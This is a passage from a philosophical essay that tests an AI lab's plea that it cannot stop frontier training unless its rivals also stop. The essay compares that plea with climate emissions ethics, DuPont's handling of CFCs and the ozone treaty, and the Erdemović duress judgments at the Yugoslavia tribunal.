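Johnson agrees that it is wrong and looks for a difference between the two cases. One possible difference is what people lose by refusing. If a dictator threatens to kill anyone who does not throw, Johnson would blame the throwers less, although he finds it hard to call them blameless. If the dictator only offers a reward, Johnson would not accept greed as an excuse, but he would sympathize with people who needed the reward to live.

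He relies most on the fact that we already have a common moral rule against contributing to the death of innocent people. We have no such rule against grazing a pasture that was safe to use until recently. People could graze there as they liked, and they may take a long time to agree that they must now stop.

This seems to be the weakest step in the argument. A rule against contributing to people's deaths is not limited to particular methods. Foot's oil merchants could not have excused themselves by saying that society had not yet agreed on a rule about cooking oil. If emissions kill people, the existing rule appears to cover them, so the driver needs to show either that her own emissions contribute to no one's death or that she has a good enough reason for them.

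The difficulty is at least as great for a lab that admits its technology could kill people. If it stopped, it would lose mainly revenue and its place in the race, which looks more like giving up the dictator's reward than suffering what he threatens.

### Whether a single drive does harm

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines a Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling car, taken purely for pleasure, and denies that the driver contributes to any harm. He argues that global warming hurts people only through storms, floods, droughts and heat waves, and that nobody can trace any of these to that one drive. In a passage quoted in *My Emissions Make No Difference* (Sandberg 2011), he recommends taking such drives while campaigning for a law against them. This is almost exactly the level-playing-field defense. In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) still hold that nobody is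 morally required to give up emitting "reasonable amounts" of greenhouse gas for fun.

Sandberg thinks the conclusion is right in typical cases but finds this argument for it too hasty, since a higher risk of climate change might itself count as a harm. He also distinguishes driving from flying. A driver emits about 8.8 kilograms of carbon dioxide for every gallon she burns, a tiny amount that would not otherwise be in the air. A round-trip flight from Stockholm to Paris emits about 35 tons, but one passenger seldom affects whether the plane flies, so she may add nothing. A lab that says the technology is coming anyway is in effect comparing itself to the passenger, but it seems more like the airline, which decides whether to fly the plane.

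An example by Derek Parfit suggests that even very small contributions to harm can be wrong. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, and each torturer presses a button that gives every victim a thousandth of an electric current. No torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but together they cause all thousand severe pain. Parfit thinks each torturer has done something as bad as inflicting severe pain on one person. The example is less useful against an ordinary driver, who is not trying to hurt anyone and may find it hard to stop driving, but it does show that people cannot escape responsibility simply by spreading the harm they do thinly across many people.

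Broome estimates the harm using a deliberately rough calculation by the climate scientist David Frame. He says that an average person born in a rich country in 1950 will emit about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide over her life. This warms the atmosphere by about half a billionth of a degree and shortens other people's lives by some months in total, or by one or two days for each year of emissions. A later estimate for an average American, which Broome (2024) summarizes in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, ranges from about half a year to six or seven years of lost life, depending on how effectively the world responds to climate change. Broome accepts that a particular person's emissions may harm nobody, but insists that they certainly do expected harm, which is the possible harm weighted by its likelihood.

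*Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* disputes this, contending that Broome's argument condemns too much and conflicts with his own defense of carbon offsetting. Galvin and Harris (2014), in *Individual Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Climate Change*, argue that neither expected harm nor rights can explain why individuals have moral obligations in problems of this kind. But Broome's position on harm seems more plausible. Billions of drives do serious damage together, and it would be surprising if none of them had any chance of making it worse.

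### Why Broome calls emitting an injustice

Broome separates the duty to make the world better from the duty of justice not to harm particular people. He thinks the duty to improve the world gives an individual little reason to cut her emissions. Bringing them to zero would cost her a few hundred dollars a year and extend other people's lives by a day or two. The same money given to a tuberculosis charity could cure someone and add years to that person's life. If only results mattered, the individual should keep emitting and donate the money she saved.

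In his view, this exchange is unjust, just as it would be unjust for a surgeon to kill one visitor and use her organs to save five patients. He gives seven reasons for thinking that emissions are unjust. Emitting is something we do, the harm is serious, and we cause it knowingly. We do not compensate the victims, most of us emit for our own benefit, and the rich suffer little from other people's emissions in return. Finally, we could easily avoid causing the harm.

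Broome's view, like Quinn's argument about rights, counts against Critch's case for the reformative lab, because doing more good than harm would not be enough to justify the harm. However, Broome says his point about acting for one's own benefit is not addressed to exceptionally altruistic people, so a lab that really gave up its profits would escape one of the seven reasons but still have to answer the other six.

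His last reason matters most for the driver's excuse. She can pay for offsets, which remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as she emits or prevent the same amount from being emitted elsewhere. Broome therefore thinks she avoids doing harm rather than compensating for it. If offsets work as he says, premise 3 is false for most rich emitters, since stopping unilaterally costs them little. A lab cannot buy the removal of as much AI danger as it creates, and giving up frontier training could destroy its business. It therefore has a better claim than the driver that stopping would mean a heavy loss.

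### Kahn's duties of precaution and restraint

Johnson derives the duty to work for an agreement from a general obligation to promote the common good. He calls it an imperfect duty, meaning that nobody can say exactly how much time and effort it requires. Elizabeth Kahn, in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, agrees that the duty exists but gives it a stricter basis. People who do risky things must take reasonable precautions against hurting others, as someone putting on a fireworks display must. A herder who cannot give up grazing can still take the precaution of helping to set up an agreement that stops the pasture from being ruined.

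People who use the pasture therefore owe more than people who merely hear about it. A passerby can choose among many good causes, but a herder has to work on this one because he is contributing to the harm. Kahn's argument also applies to people who deny any general duty to help others, because it relies only on the duty not to harm them. On her view, a lab that asked for regulation would be taking a precaution that its own conduct made necessary, not doing the public a favor. The more dangerous that conduct was, the more effort the lab would owe.

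Kahn thinks the herders can justifiably keep grazing, because they depend on the pasture to feed and clothe their families, and giving it up would be as bad for them as the disaster they are trying to prevent. But she also thinks a person probably must stop contributing to a harm of this kind when the harm is serious, each contribution makes it worse, stopping is not excessively burdensome, and no moral reasons favor contributing. A lab could deny that it meets the last two conditions. Its investors and engineers would lose a great deal if it stopped, but unlike the herders, they would not go hungry.

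Agreements can take years, and much of the damage may happen in the meantime. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, therefore adds a duty of restraint, building on the work of the philosopher Julia Nefsky. The duty applies when a serious harm is imminent, when it is still "up in the air" whether it will happen, and when enough restraint of the relevant kind could help prevent it. Someone can have this duty even if her restraint alone would make no difference.

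Kahn illustrates the idea with three chemicals that are harmless separately but together form a gas that kills six people. Twenty people release the first chemical into a lake, thirty the second and forty the third. One of Parfit's principles would require only the twenty to hold back, since they are the smallest group who could prevent the deaths. Kahn objects that this plan fails if even one of them disobeys, and that it is unfair to put the whole burden on them. She prefers to ask all ninety to hold back, with exceptions for people who have especially strong reasons to act.

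Kahn's duty lapses if the harm is inevitable. A lab that asks for binding limits can hardly claim that the harm from the race to build more powerful AI is inevitable, since it presumably believes those limits could still prevent the disaster. It could still argue that the danger is not imminent, or that restraint by AI companies would not help. But if Kahn is right, the absence of a law is not enough to release it from restraint.

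### Whether holding back sends a signal

Marion Hourdequin objects that Johnson treats lone reductions as having no effect on other people. A herder who visibly cuts her herd shows the others that she is willing to cooperate, which may lead them to cut theirs and make an agreement easier to reach. This is plausible if many herders are conditional cooperators, as many of the students in the public goods experiments were. *They reduce, we reduce*, a study of public attitudes, provides some support at the level of countries. It found that people who thought other countries were willing to act, or that the major emitters were already making substantial efforts, were more supportive of climate policies at home. This correlation may partly reflect the optimism of people who already like climate policy.

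Kahn accepts that restraint can work this way but thinks it works best as part of an attempt to establish a common rule. Until herders agree on a rule, they may honestly disagree about what a fair cut is, since one may have more children to feed and another could earn a living elsewhere. Johnson's 2003 article also leaves some room for lone reductions. People who call for sacrifices they have not made look like hypocrites to many listeners, so they may need to cut back first to convince others that they are sincere. Johnson has since accepted, in answer to Hourdequin, that we should make limited reductions to support the effort to organize.

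These writers therefore disagree less than they first appear to. None of them now thinks that a herder can discharge her duty just by quietly shrinking her herd, or that her own herd is irrelevant while she campaigns. How much she should cut depends partly on whether others would notice. One driver among millions can leave her car at home for a year without anybody noticing, but a lab's rivals would notice within days if it stopped training.

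### What still separates a lab from a driver

Billions of people emit carbon dioxide, while only a few companies train frontier models. Kahn points out that when a commons has few users, one user's support can significantly affect whether an agreement succeeds. A lab can also name the rivals it is waiting for and say what they would have to do before it stopped, whereas a driver cannot make such an offer to every other driver in the world.

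The shares also differ enormously in size. Broome puts a rich person's emissions at perhaps 20 or 30 tonnes a year, and Sandberg puts the world's at about 28 billion tonnes, so one person's share is roughly a billionth. If five equally advanced labs were racing, each would account for a fifth of the race. It would be fairer to compare the labs with the large fossil fuel producers, which *Mitigation Duties* treats as having different duties from individuals and states, or with a manufacturer such as DuPont, which called for limits on chemicals it made.

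Johnson expressly excludes anyone whose own use is large enough to damage the commons alone. No driver could cause climate change by herself, but if one lab's model could cause a catastrophe by itself, Johnson's argument does not cover the lab's responsibility for that danger. The lab would be closer to another of his examples, a murderer who gives his victim many small doses of poison. No single dose is fatal, but the poisoner controls all of them and can prevent the death by stopping. Some dangers of the race build up from everyone's conduct, as when each lab shortens its safety tests because the others have shortened theirs. A lab might reasonably say that it cannot end that pressure alone, but this does not address the danger from the model it is training itself.

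Driving and heating a home are also part of ordinary life. Kahn observes that when many causes combine, we often hold responsible the person who did something unusual, and no herder on the pasture does anything unusual. Almost everything people buy takes fossil fuel to produce, so stopping all emissions at once, without offsets, would mean giving up normal life. This does little to excuse Sinnott-Armstrong's Sunday driver, who could easily stay at home. Her defense depends almost entirely on the claim that her drive is harmless. It does little to excuse a lab either. Millions of people may rely on its released models, which is a reason to keep those models running but does not require the lab to train a more dangerous one.

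## DuPont's call for limits on the chemicals it made

In the mid-1970s the American chemical company DuPont owned nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and more than half of the capacity in the United States, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Like a frontier lab, it was one of a few large producers, unlike a single driver, whose share of the world's carbon dioxide emissions is tiny. DuPont sold CFCs as Freon, for refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and plastic foam. It resisted limits on them for about twelve years, then asked governments to limit them worldwide, and went on making them for about nine more years.

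### From the first warning to the ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life on earth from ultraviolet radiation. Less ozone would mean more skin cancer and more crop damage.

DuPont helped pay for research into the theory, but it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. It warned that industries using CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. In 1975 it pledged to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment."

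The consumer products company Johnson Wax acted sooner, giving up CFC spray cans in 1975. Many competitors followed, and in 1978 the United States banned nonessential uses of CFCs in aerosols. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans, but the rest of Europe kept using CFCs in aerosols (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and other US manufacturers lost 20% of the global market because of the American ban.

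When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to regulate the remaining uses, DuPont helped organize a lobby group against the plan. It also stopped its research on substitutes, on which it had spent about $70 million in the late 1970s (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). Greenpeace's hostile study *Du Pont* attributes this to Ronald Reagan's election, which removed the threat of regulation. But the science had also become less alarming. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%.

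British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The following summer, two DuPont scientists worked out what would happen if CFC production kept growing and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that production should not rise above its existing level.

### What DuPont said about acting alone

In September 1986 DuPont published a position statement supporting a United Nations protocol to limit CFC emissions worldwide. It argued that the problem was global and that controls raised questions of trade and fairness, so "only cooperative action among countries will be effective." It still saw no immediate hazard in current emissions, but thought it imprudent to let them keep growing when nobody could specify a safe rate of growth.

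American officials objected more bluntly to acting alone. In questions for a March 1987 meeting, the Commerce Department wrote that unilateral action in the 1970s had not reduced CFC emissions and would be no more successful this time (Reagan Library, *Stratospheric Ozone V (1 of 12)*, 2024). White House officials warned in a memo released by the National Security Archive that American action alone would not protect the ozone layer and would put American businesses at a disadvantage. The State Department called unilateral controls the "worst possible outcome" for industry.

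The Commerce Department's history is doubtful. According to DuPont's own statement, world production fell after the aerosol restrictions and stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. Production returned to that level by 1986 because other uses grew, so comparing only the first and last years would show no improvement. But the atmosphere received less CFC in the years between, and production in 1986 would presumably have been higher if Americans had kept using CFCs in spray cans.

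The negotiations soon went beyond what DuPont had asked for. The company wanted a cap, but Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, called even a 20% cut "totally unacceptable" and said that just holding the amount of CFCs in the atmosphere steady would take an 85% cut. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze production at its 1986 level and then halved it by the end of the century. Maxwell and Briscoe say DuPont supported the treaty because it expected stricter rules at home otherwise. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, told Grist (2011) that DuPont and other American firms protested loudly against the 50% cut until early 1988.

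In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere, by 1.7% to 3% overall and by up to 6% in winter. Within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Joseph Glas set the turn of the century as the target and urged governments to ratify the treaty faster.

### What DuPont stood to gain

Maxwell and Briscoe think that DuPont's pursuit of profit shaped the treaty, along with the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. CFCs had become a poor business because the aerosol ban had left manufacturers with too many plants, and inflation-adjusted prices had not risen in more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill or money to make them. Its customers could afford the higher price, because the chemical was a small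 part of the cost of a refrigerator, but they wouldn't pay it while CFCs were still on sale, so only governments could create a market for the substitutes. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, later quoted a DuPont manager as saying that companies in this industry "make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle."

Parson rejects a stronger version of this story, in which DuPont already had a secret substitute and the American government pushed the treaty through to help it. He traces that version to a 1993 article whose authors interviewed executives at DuPont's British rival ICI and believed them. In his account, DuPont had done no further research since about 1980 and told the EPA in 1986, just as it had in 1979, that substitutes were possible in principle but expensive and years away. The important breakthroughs came from early 1988 onward, and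 the threat of regulation prompted the work that led to them.

The patent record supports him on the timing. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, compared molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone, and found that patents and research on the replacements increased substantially after countries signed the Protocol. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues instead that progress on alternatives began long before the treaty and made political action easier. They disagree partly about what counts as having an alternative. By 1980 DuPont knew which compounds might work, but not how to make them cheaply or whether they were safe to breathe.

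DuPont could have expected to beat its competitors to substitutes even if it hadn't yet done so, so Parson's evidence doesn't rule out a profit motive, but it does make the profit look uncertain. Congress later taxed some of DuPont's windfall from scarcer CFCs and restricted several of the substitutes, and electronics firms switched to cleaning circuit boards with water instead of waiting for a new solvent. If DuPont had been sure that strict limits would enrich it, it would probably have welcomed the 50% cut.

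Even if DuPont cared only about profit, it could have been telling the truth about acting alone. If it alone had stopped making CFCs, customers could have bought them from someone else, whereas a rule for everyone would have forced customers to buy the expensive substitutes. Premise 3 of the defense, that whoever stops alone loses heavily, is therefore compatible with a large profit from stopping together. On Quinn's view of blame, the motive affects what we think of DuPont's managers more than it affects whether they were entitled to keep selling. But Premise 3 is weaker for DuPont than for an AI lab. DuPont also made nylon and many other things, so it could have given up a barely profitable product without going out of business, while a lab that gave up frontier training might not survive.

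### What leaving alone would have achieved

DuPont still made between 20% and 25% of the world's CFCs in 1986, according to Montague, an environmental newsletter writer. The world was using over a million tonnes of CFCs a year. The effect of an immediate exit by DuPont would have depended on how much of its business rivals picked up.

| Share of DuPont's sales that rivals replace | Fall in world output | Tonnes avoided per year |
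|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 250,000 |
| Half | 12.5% | 125,000 |
| All | 0% | 0 |

Time reported that negotiators designed the Montreal Protocol to bring a net cut of 35% by 1999. DuPont's exit alone would have achieved about 70% of that cut, more than ten years earlier, if nobody had replaced its output, and a little over a third if rivals had replaced half. Both cuts would have fallen far short of the 85% needed to stop CFCs from accumulating, and growth elsewhere would have eroded them. At 3% growth a year, world output would have returned to its old level in about ten years with no replacement and in under five with half replaced, although it would still have been lower than if DuPont had carried on.

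DuPont had many rivals. A list of producers from UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, includes ICI in Britain, Hoechst in West Germany and several companies in Japan and the United States. But CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so replacements for DuPont's would have had to come mostly from plants near its customers. American law later gave each company an allowance based on what it had produced in 1986. eCFR's *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances* lists DuPont's allowance for CFC-11, one of the two most common types, as 33.8 million kilograms. Allied-Signal had 23.1 million and Elf Atochem 21.8 million. Those two would have had to raise their combined output by three-quarters to replace DuPont's. They could eventually have done so by building plants, but that meant investing in a chemical that governments were considering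 banning.

If DuPont had stopped production alone, its customers would have looked for another supplier, so rivals would likely have replaced some of its output, and perhaps a good deal of it. The fall in world production after the aerosol ban doesn't show otherwise, because the ban removed demand for the chemicals in spray cans. Premise 4, that stopping alone would barely reduce the harm, is plausible for DuPont only if rivals would have replaced nearly all of its output, and nobody at the company seems to have published an estimate of how much they would have replaced.

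An exit by the largest producer could also have changed what others did. When DuPont announced its phase-out in 1988, the head of the EPA called it an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could be available soon. DuPont's managers knew that customers would speed up their own plans, and one vice-president argued that rivals would announce their withdrawal first if DuPont waited. But a treaty existed by 1988, so the same announcement in 1980 might have had much less effect.

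### Which years the defense covers

DuPont did more than withhold help, which is all the advocate of higher taxes does. Most of the gas escaped from other people's spray cans and refrigerators, but that does little to support a claim that DuPont only enabled harm. A spray can releases its propellant in normal use, and Foot's merchants also relied on their customers to eat the poisoned oil. DuPont differs from the merchants in what it knew. Until 1974 it had no good reason to think CFCs were dangerous, and its ignorance excuses those years without the level-playing-field defense.

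The defense does not apply to DuPont from 1974 to 1986, because anyone who uses it must want a binding rule, and DuPont was fighting the proposed rules. Johnson condemns firms that do so. DuPont's real argument in those years was that the evidence was too weak, which was more reasonable in 1983 than in 1980. That argument did not concern what rivals would do.

That leaves the period after September 1986, but even then DuPont was asking for a cap on emissions, not an end to them. It believed that current output was safe, so it was offering only to stop increasing output if its rivals did too. The defense could excuse DuPont for expanding alongside them until a treaty came, but not for continuing to produce at the existing level, which it was not yet offering to give up on any terms.

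DuPont accepted in March 1988 that production had to end, and from then on it had a better claim to be a conditional cooperator. It was also now asking for time on behalf of customers who owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed CFCs. That is a reasonable ground for supplying CFCs for existing refrigerators, but not for new spray cans, because other propellants had been on the market since the 1970s.

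DuPont's 1975 pledge makes all of this harder to excuse. The company said it would stop making the chemicals if the science showed a serious threat, and it did not make this conditional on ICI or other rivals stopping too. It made the promise while asking Congress to hold off, so lawmakers had some reason to rely on it. A company that gains time this way cannot fairly add, once the evidence is in, that it will stop only if its competitors do.

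Whether DuPont broke the pledge depends on when there was enough evidence to trigger it. By 1980 the National Academy of Sciences had predicted a 16% loss of ozone, which critics can cite, but the Academy soon lowered that figure. In 1986 DuPont's own scientists found a danger in further growth of output, but not in existing output. By March 1988 the threat was clear by any standard, and the company responded within days, though its plan was to stop production in about twelve years.

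### What made the offers to stop believable

DuPont could interpret the 1975 pledge almost as it liked, though later commitments left it less room to do so. The pledge did not specify how much ozone loss would be significant, who would judge whether research was credible, or how soon production would end.

| Commitment | What had to happen first | Who judged whether it had happened | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
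| DuPont's pledge, 1975 | Credible research showing a significant threat | DuPont | None |
| DuPont's support for limits, 1986 | An international agreement | Governments | None |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ratification by enough countries | Governments | A freeze from 1989, a 50% cut by the end of the century |
| DuPont's phase-out, 1988 | Nothing further | Nobody needed to | About 2000 |

The Protocol made it possible to check a promise of "we will if the others will". Each member had to report its production every year, and everyone could compare the total with 1986. Members also agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries that stayed out, which made it harder for those countries to profit from the members' restraint. DuPont's 1988 announcement was also easy to check, because anyone could see around 2000 whether its plants were still running.

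A fixed deadline also makes it easier to see when a company wants to change it. In January 1990, according to the Cry Wolf Project, DuPont testified that moving the CFC phaseout up to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption." Yet by 1991 its executives were urging the EPA to speed up the timetable, and in November 1992 governments agreed to end production by January 1996, six months before the date DuPont had warned against. *Producers of CFC alternatives gear up for 1996 phaseout* describes manufacturers already expanding their plants to make the substitutes.

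DuPont's spending on substitutes also made its later promises more believable. It revived its research on them in 1986, and Falkner reports that it committed over $30 million to this work in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. It could recover that investment only if the world gave up CFCs, so the profit motive that makes DuPont less admirable also made it more likely to keep its word. A lab that asks for limits on frontier training usually has no replacement product that would sell only once those limits were in force. Outsiders therefore have more reason to insist that the lab state in advance what would make it stop, who would decide, and by when.

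## The soldier whose victims would have died anyway

Nobody knows how much of DuPont's output its rivals would have replaced if it alone had stopped making CFCs. There was much less doubt that others would have taken the place of Dražen Erdemović, a 23-year-old private in the Bosnian Serb army. In July 1995 his superiors ordered him and other soldiers to shoot prisoners. If he had refused, his commander would probably have had him killed, and the others would have shot the prisoners anyway.

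Premises 3 and 4 of the level-playing-field defense are about as strong as they can be in his case, because if he had refused alone, he would have been killed and nobody would have been saved. But he also shot people himself. If personal loss and futility can excuse doing harm, they should excuse it in his case.

### The killings at Branjevo farm

Earlier that month the Bosnian Serb army had captured Srebrenica, a town the United Nations had declared a safe area, and taken thousands of Bosnian Muslim men prisoner. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) described what followed in *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović, Judgement* (1997). On 16 July, Erdemović and seven others from his unit went to a farm near the village of Pilica without knowing why. There they learned that buses would bring men and boys from Srebrenica for them to execute. Erdemović testified that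 he refused, and that his commander told him to hand over his rifle and stand in line with the victims. He had a wife and a nine-month-old son, and feared for them too.

Erdemović obeyed. The shooting lasted from ten in the morning until about three in the afternoon and killed about 1,200 people. He thought he had personally shot about 70 of them. A lieutenant colonel then ordered the soldiers to kill about 500 more men in a public building in Pilica. This time Erdemović refused, and he came to no harm because three comrades supported him. Refusing together was evidently safer than refusing alone, but by his account the 500 men were still killed.

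He confessed before any authority was looking for him. In November 1996 the tribunal sentenced him to ten years in prison. It did not take the threat into account, because he had only his own word for it. On appeal in October 1997, the judges decided by three votes to two that duress (here, a threat of imminent death) could reduce the sentence of a soldier who had killed innocent people but could not be a complete defense. They also found that he had not properly understood his guilty plea, and sent the case to a new panel.

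He pleaded guilty again, and this time the prosecution agreed that he had acted under threat of death. In *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović, Sentencing Judgement* (1998), the new judges found a real risk that he would have died if he had disobeyed. They gave him five years, two fewer than the prosecution and defense had jointly recommended. Neither side appealed, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*, and he went to Norway to serve his sentence.

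### Why the majority refused to acquit

Judges Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah explained their votes in a joint opinion issued with the appeal judgment (ICTY 1997). They accepted that a person who commits a crime under threat of death is less to blame for it. But national laws conflicted on whether such a threat could excuse killing, so the two judges looked for the rule that would best protect civilians in war. They quoted English judges who feared that a gang leader could give his followers immunity by terrorizing them. McDonald and Vohrah thought the danger was greater in war, where commanders often threaten soldiers who hesitate.

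McDonald and Vohrah then considered whether to make an exception for victims who would have died anyway. An Italian court had made one for Masetti, who had organized the execution of two partisans on his battalion commander's orders. It acquitted him because sacrificing his own life would not have saved them. McDonald and Vohrah called this approach a "half-way house". A court following it would acquit a soldier who helped to shoot doomed prisoners, but convict a father who shot innocent people to stop someone from killing his child. An ordinary person might give in to either threat. They argued that if the excuse depends on what we can fairly expect of frightened people, it should not depend on whether the victims were doomed.

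This is right about fear, which is no weaker when refusing would save somebody. But we can reasonably ask more of a person when his sacrifice would save 70 people than when it would save none, so whether the victims would have died anyway matters even to an excuse.

The two judges also held soldiers to a higher standard than civilians, because anyone who becomes a soldier must have considered that they might die violently. They denied that their rule required pointless heroism, since a court could reduce the sentence and in some cases impose no punishment.

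### Cassese's dissent

Antonio Cassese, the presiding judge, would have allowed the defense in rare cases. In his *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese* (1997), he set out four conditions:

1. The accused acted under an immediate threat of severe and irreparable harm to life or limb.
2. He had no adequate way of escaping it.
3. The crime was not out of proportion to the threat.
4. He had not voluntarily brought the situation about.

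Cassese thought that someone who saves himself by killing a person who would otherwise have lived might never satisfy the third condition. But if other soldiers will kill the prisoners whatever he does, his refusal only adds his own death to theirs. Cassese found this distinction in the trials after the Second World War. One defendant, a Danish camp guard named Jepsen, shot six prisoners during a mass killing and said that a superior had forced him to at gunpoint. The judge-advocate, who advised the British military court on the law, accepted that duress could be a defense. The court convicted Jepsen but sentenced him to life imprisonment instead of death because he might have acted under some compulsion.

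Cassese did not think a lighter sentence solved the problem. A court that convicts someone declares that he should have acted differently, however lenient the sentence, and Cassese did not believe that a soldier should have to die for nothing. The majority could reply that killing the prisoners was still wrong, even if hardly anyone in Erdemović's place would have refused. They disagreed partly about whether the threat justified what he did or only excused it. Cassese did not distinguish justification from excuse, since he called the crime the lesser of two evils but also said that the law should not demand martyrdom.

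He wanted Erdemović to stand trial rather than be acquitted outright. The court would have had to ask whether Erdemović had joined his unit, or stayed in it, knowing that it intended to commit crimes of this kind. If so, Erdemović could not plead duress. Erdemović said he had chosen the unit because its work was blowing up artillery. The court would also have had to consider whether the victims would have died whatever Erdemović did.

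Even on Cassese's view, the certainty of the victims' deaths helps Erdemović only because his commander was threatening to kill him. A soldier at the farm who faced no threat, and shot prisoners because others would have shot them anyway, would have failed the first condition. In terms of the level-playing-field defense, premise 4 supports an excuse here only if premise 3 also holds.

### Franz and Hans

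The soldier's replaceability would be a much stronger defence if it showed that he had not done harm at all. The counterfactual test appears to show this. In one version, an agent does harm only if the harm would not have happened in his absence, and otherwise merely allows it. The test gives the right answer in simple cases. If I push a man's head under water and he drowns, I do harm, because he would have lived had I not been there. If I fail to rescue a drowning man, I merely allow harm, because he would have drowned without me too.

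In Howard-Snyder's counterexample, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an SS officer named Franz tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the victim in the same way at the same time. The counterfactual test therefore implies that Franz merely allowed the death. But he plainly killed the victim, and Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's availability does not make what Franz did any less wrong.

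The test gives an even stranger result if every soldier at the farm was as replaceable as Erdemović. Each would then have merely allowed the deaths of the people he shot, and no one would have killed the about 1,200 people shot dead there.

It does not help to ask instead what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Kagan points out that someone who watches a person drown could have saved her by acting differently, so he would count as doing harm too, and the distinction between doing and allowing harm would disappear.

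Bennett tried another approach, on which an agent does harm if most of the ways he could have behaved would not have led to it. Howard-Snyder replied with an assassin named Sassan, who shoots his victim while a second assassin waits across the street to do it if he hesitates. Most of the things Sassan could have done would still have ended in the victim's death, yet he is obviously a killer. Bennett answered that we should consider the death from Sassan's own bullet, which would not have happened without him, rather than simply the fact that the victim died. But a lab that accepts this answer can no longer use the models its rivals would have built to argue that it merely allows the harm its own model does, because that model would not have existed without the lab.

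### The scientist who takes the weapons job

A replaceable person who does harm might have a good reason for doing it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the plea "if I don't do it, someone else will" in a 1975 paper, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons, although he thinks it would be better if nobody did the research. Glover notes that a hired killer or the supervisor of a gas chamber could make the same plea, because someone will always take such jobs. Few people would accept the plea from them, but Glover, who judges acts by their results, thinks it is hard to refute.

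He distinguishes this plea from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter, which he rejects with an example similar to Parfit's torturers. If a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates, the villagers go just as hungry as if each bandit had stolen a whole lunch. This example does not rebut the weapons scientist's plea, because the scientist may be making a large contribution and claims only that somebody else would have made it.

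Glover answers the scientist by looking at what else would change if the scientist refused the job. He could look for socially useful research, which the person who took the job in his place might never have done. His refusal might lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues and start what Glover calls a spiral, in which each refusal encourages others. He could also campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that none of this may be enough when the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and has little hope of finding other work.

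Bernard Williams describes almost exactly this person in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, has poor health and small children, and the family is under strain because his wife has to support them. An older chemist offers him a job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but the chemist tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue it with more zeal. George can therefore say, as Erdemović could not, that his replacement would do more harm than he would.

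Williams thinks utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, implies that George should take the job, and he thinks this is the wrong answer. In his view, we are specially responsible for what we do ourselves, not for what other people do. His deeper objection concerns integrity, by which he means the connection between a person's actions and the convictions he has built his life on. A utilitarian expects George to set those convictions aside whenever somebody else's plans change which act would produce the most happiness.

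Some consequentialists might not give George the advice that Williams expects. Schummer (2018), in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, argues that such research is wrong on utilitarian grounds as well as others. Glover answers Williams more directly. He argues that a person who insists on keeping his own hands clean may leave other people worse off. Admiring someone who cannot bring himself to do a terrible thing does not commit us to agreeing that he was right to refuse. Glover also doubts that strong feelings are always a good guide to what is right, since an atheist brought up to attend church may still feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday.

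This reply is persuasive if George's presence in the laboratory would save lives, since people who would otherwise die in a gas attack have little reason to care about his integrity. But it depends on the older chemist's prediction being correct, which Williams stipulates.

### How much of this a lab can use

A lab's plea of duress is much weaker than Erdemović's. If the lab stopped, it would risk losing revenue, staff and influence, but nobody would shoot its executives, so the plea fails Cassese's first condition. American sentencing guidelines, which McDonald and Vohrah cite, let a court reduce a sentence for coercion that falls short of a complete defense. The defendant must ordinarily have faced a threat of physical injury, substantial damage to property or something similar, arising from another person's unlawful act or from a natural emergency. Releasing a better model is not unlawful,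 so pressure from a competitor that does so would not ordinarily qualify. Lord Simon, a British judge whom McDonald and Vohrah also quote, thought courts should be able to consider even a threat to someone's savings. On his view, commercial pressure might earn a lab some leniency, though not an acquittal.

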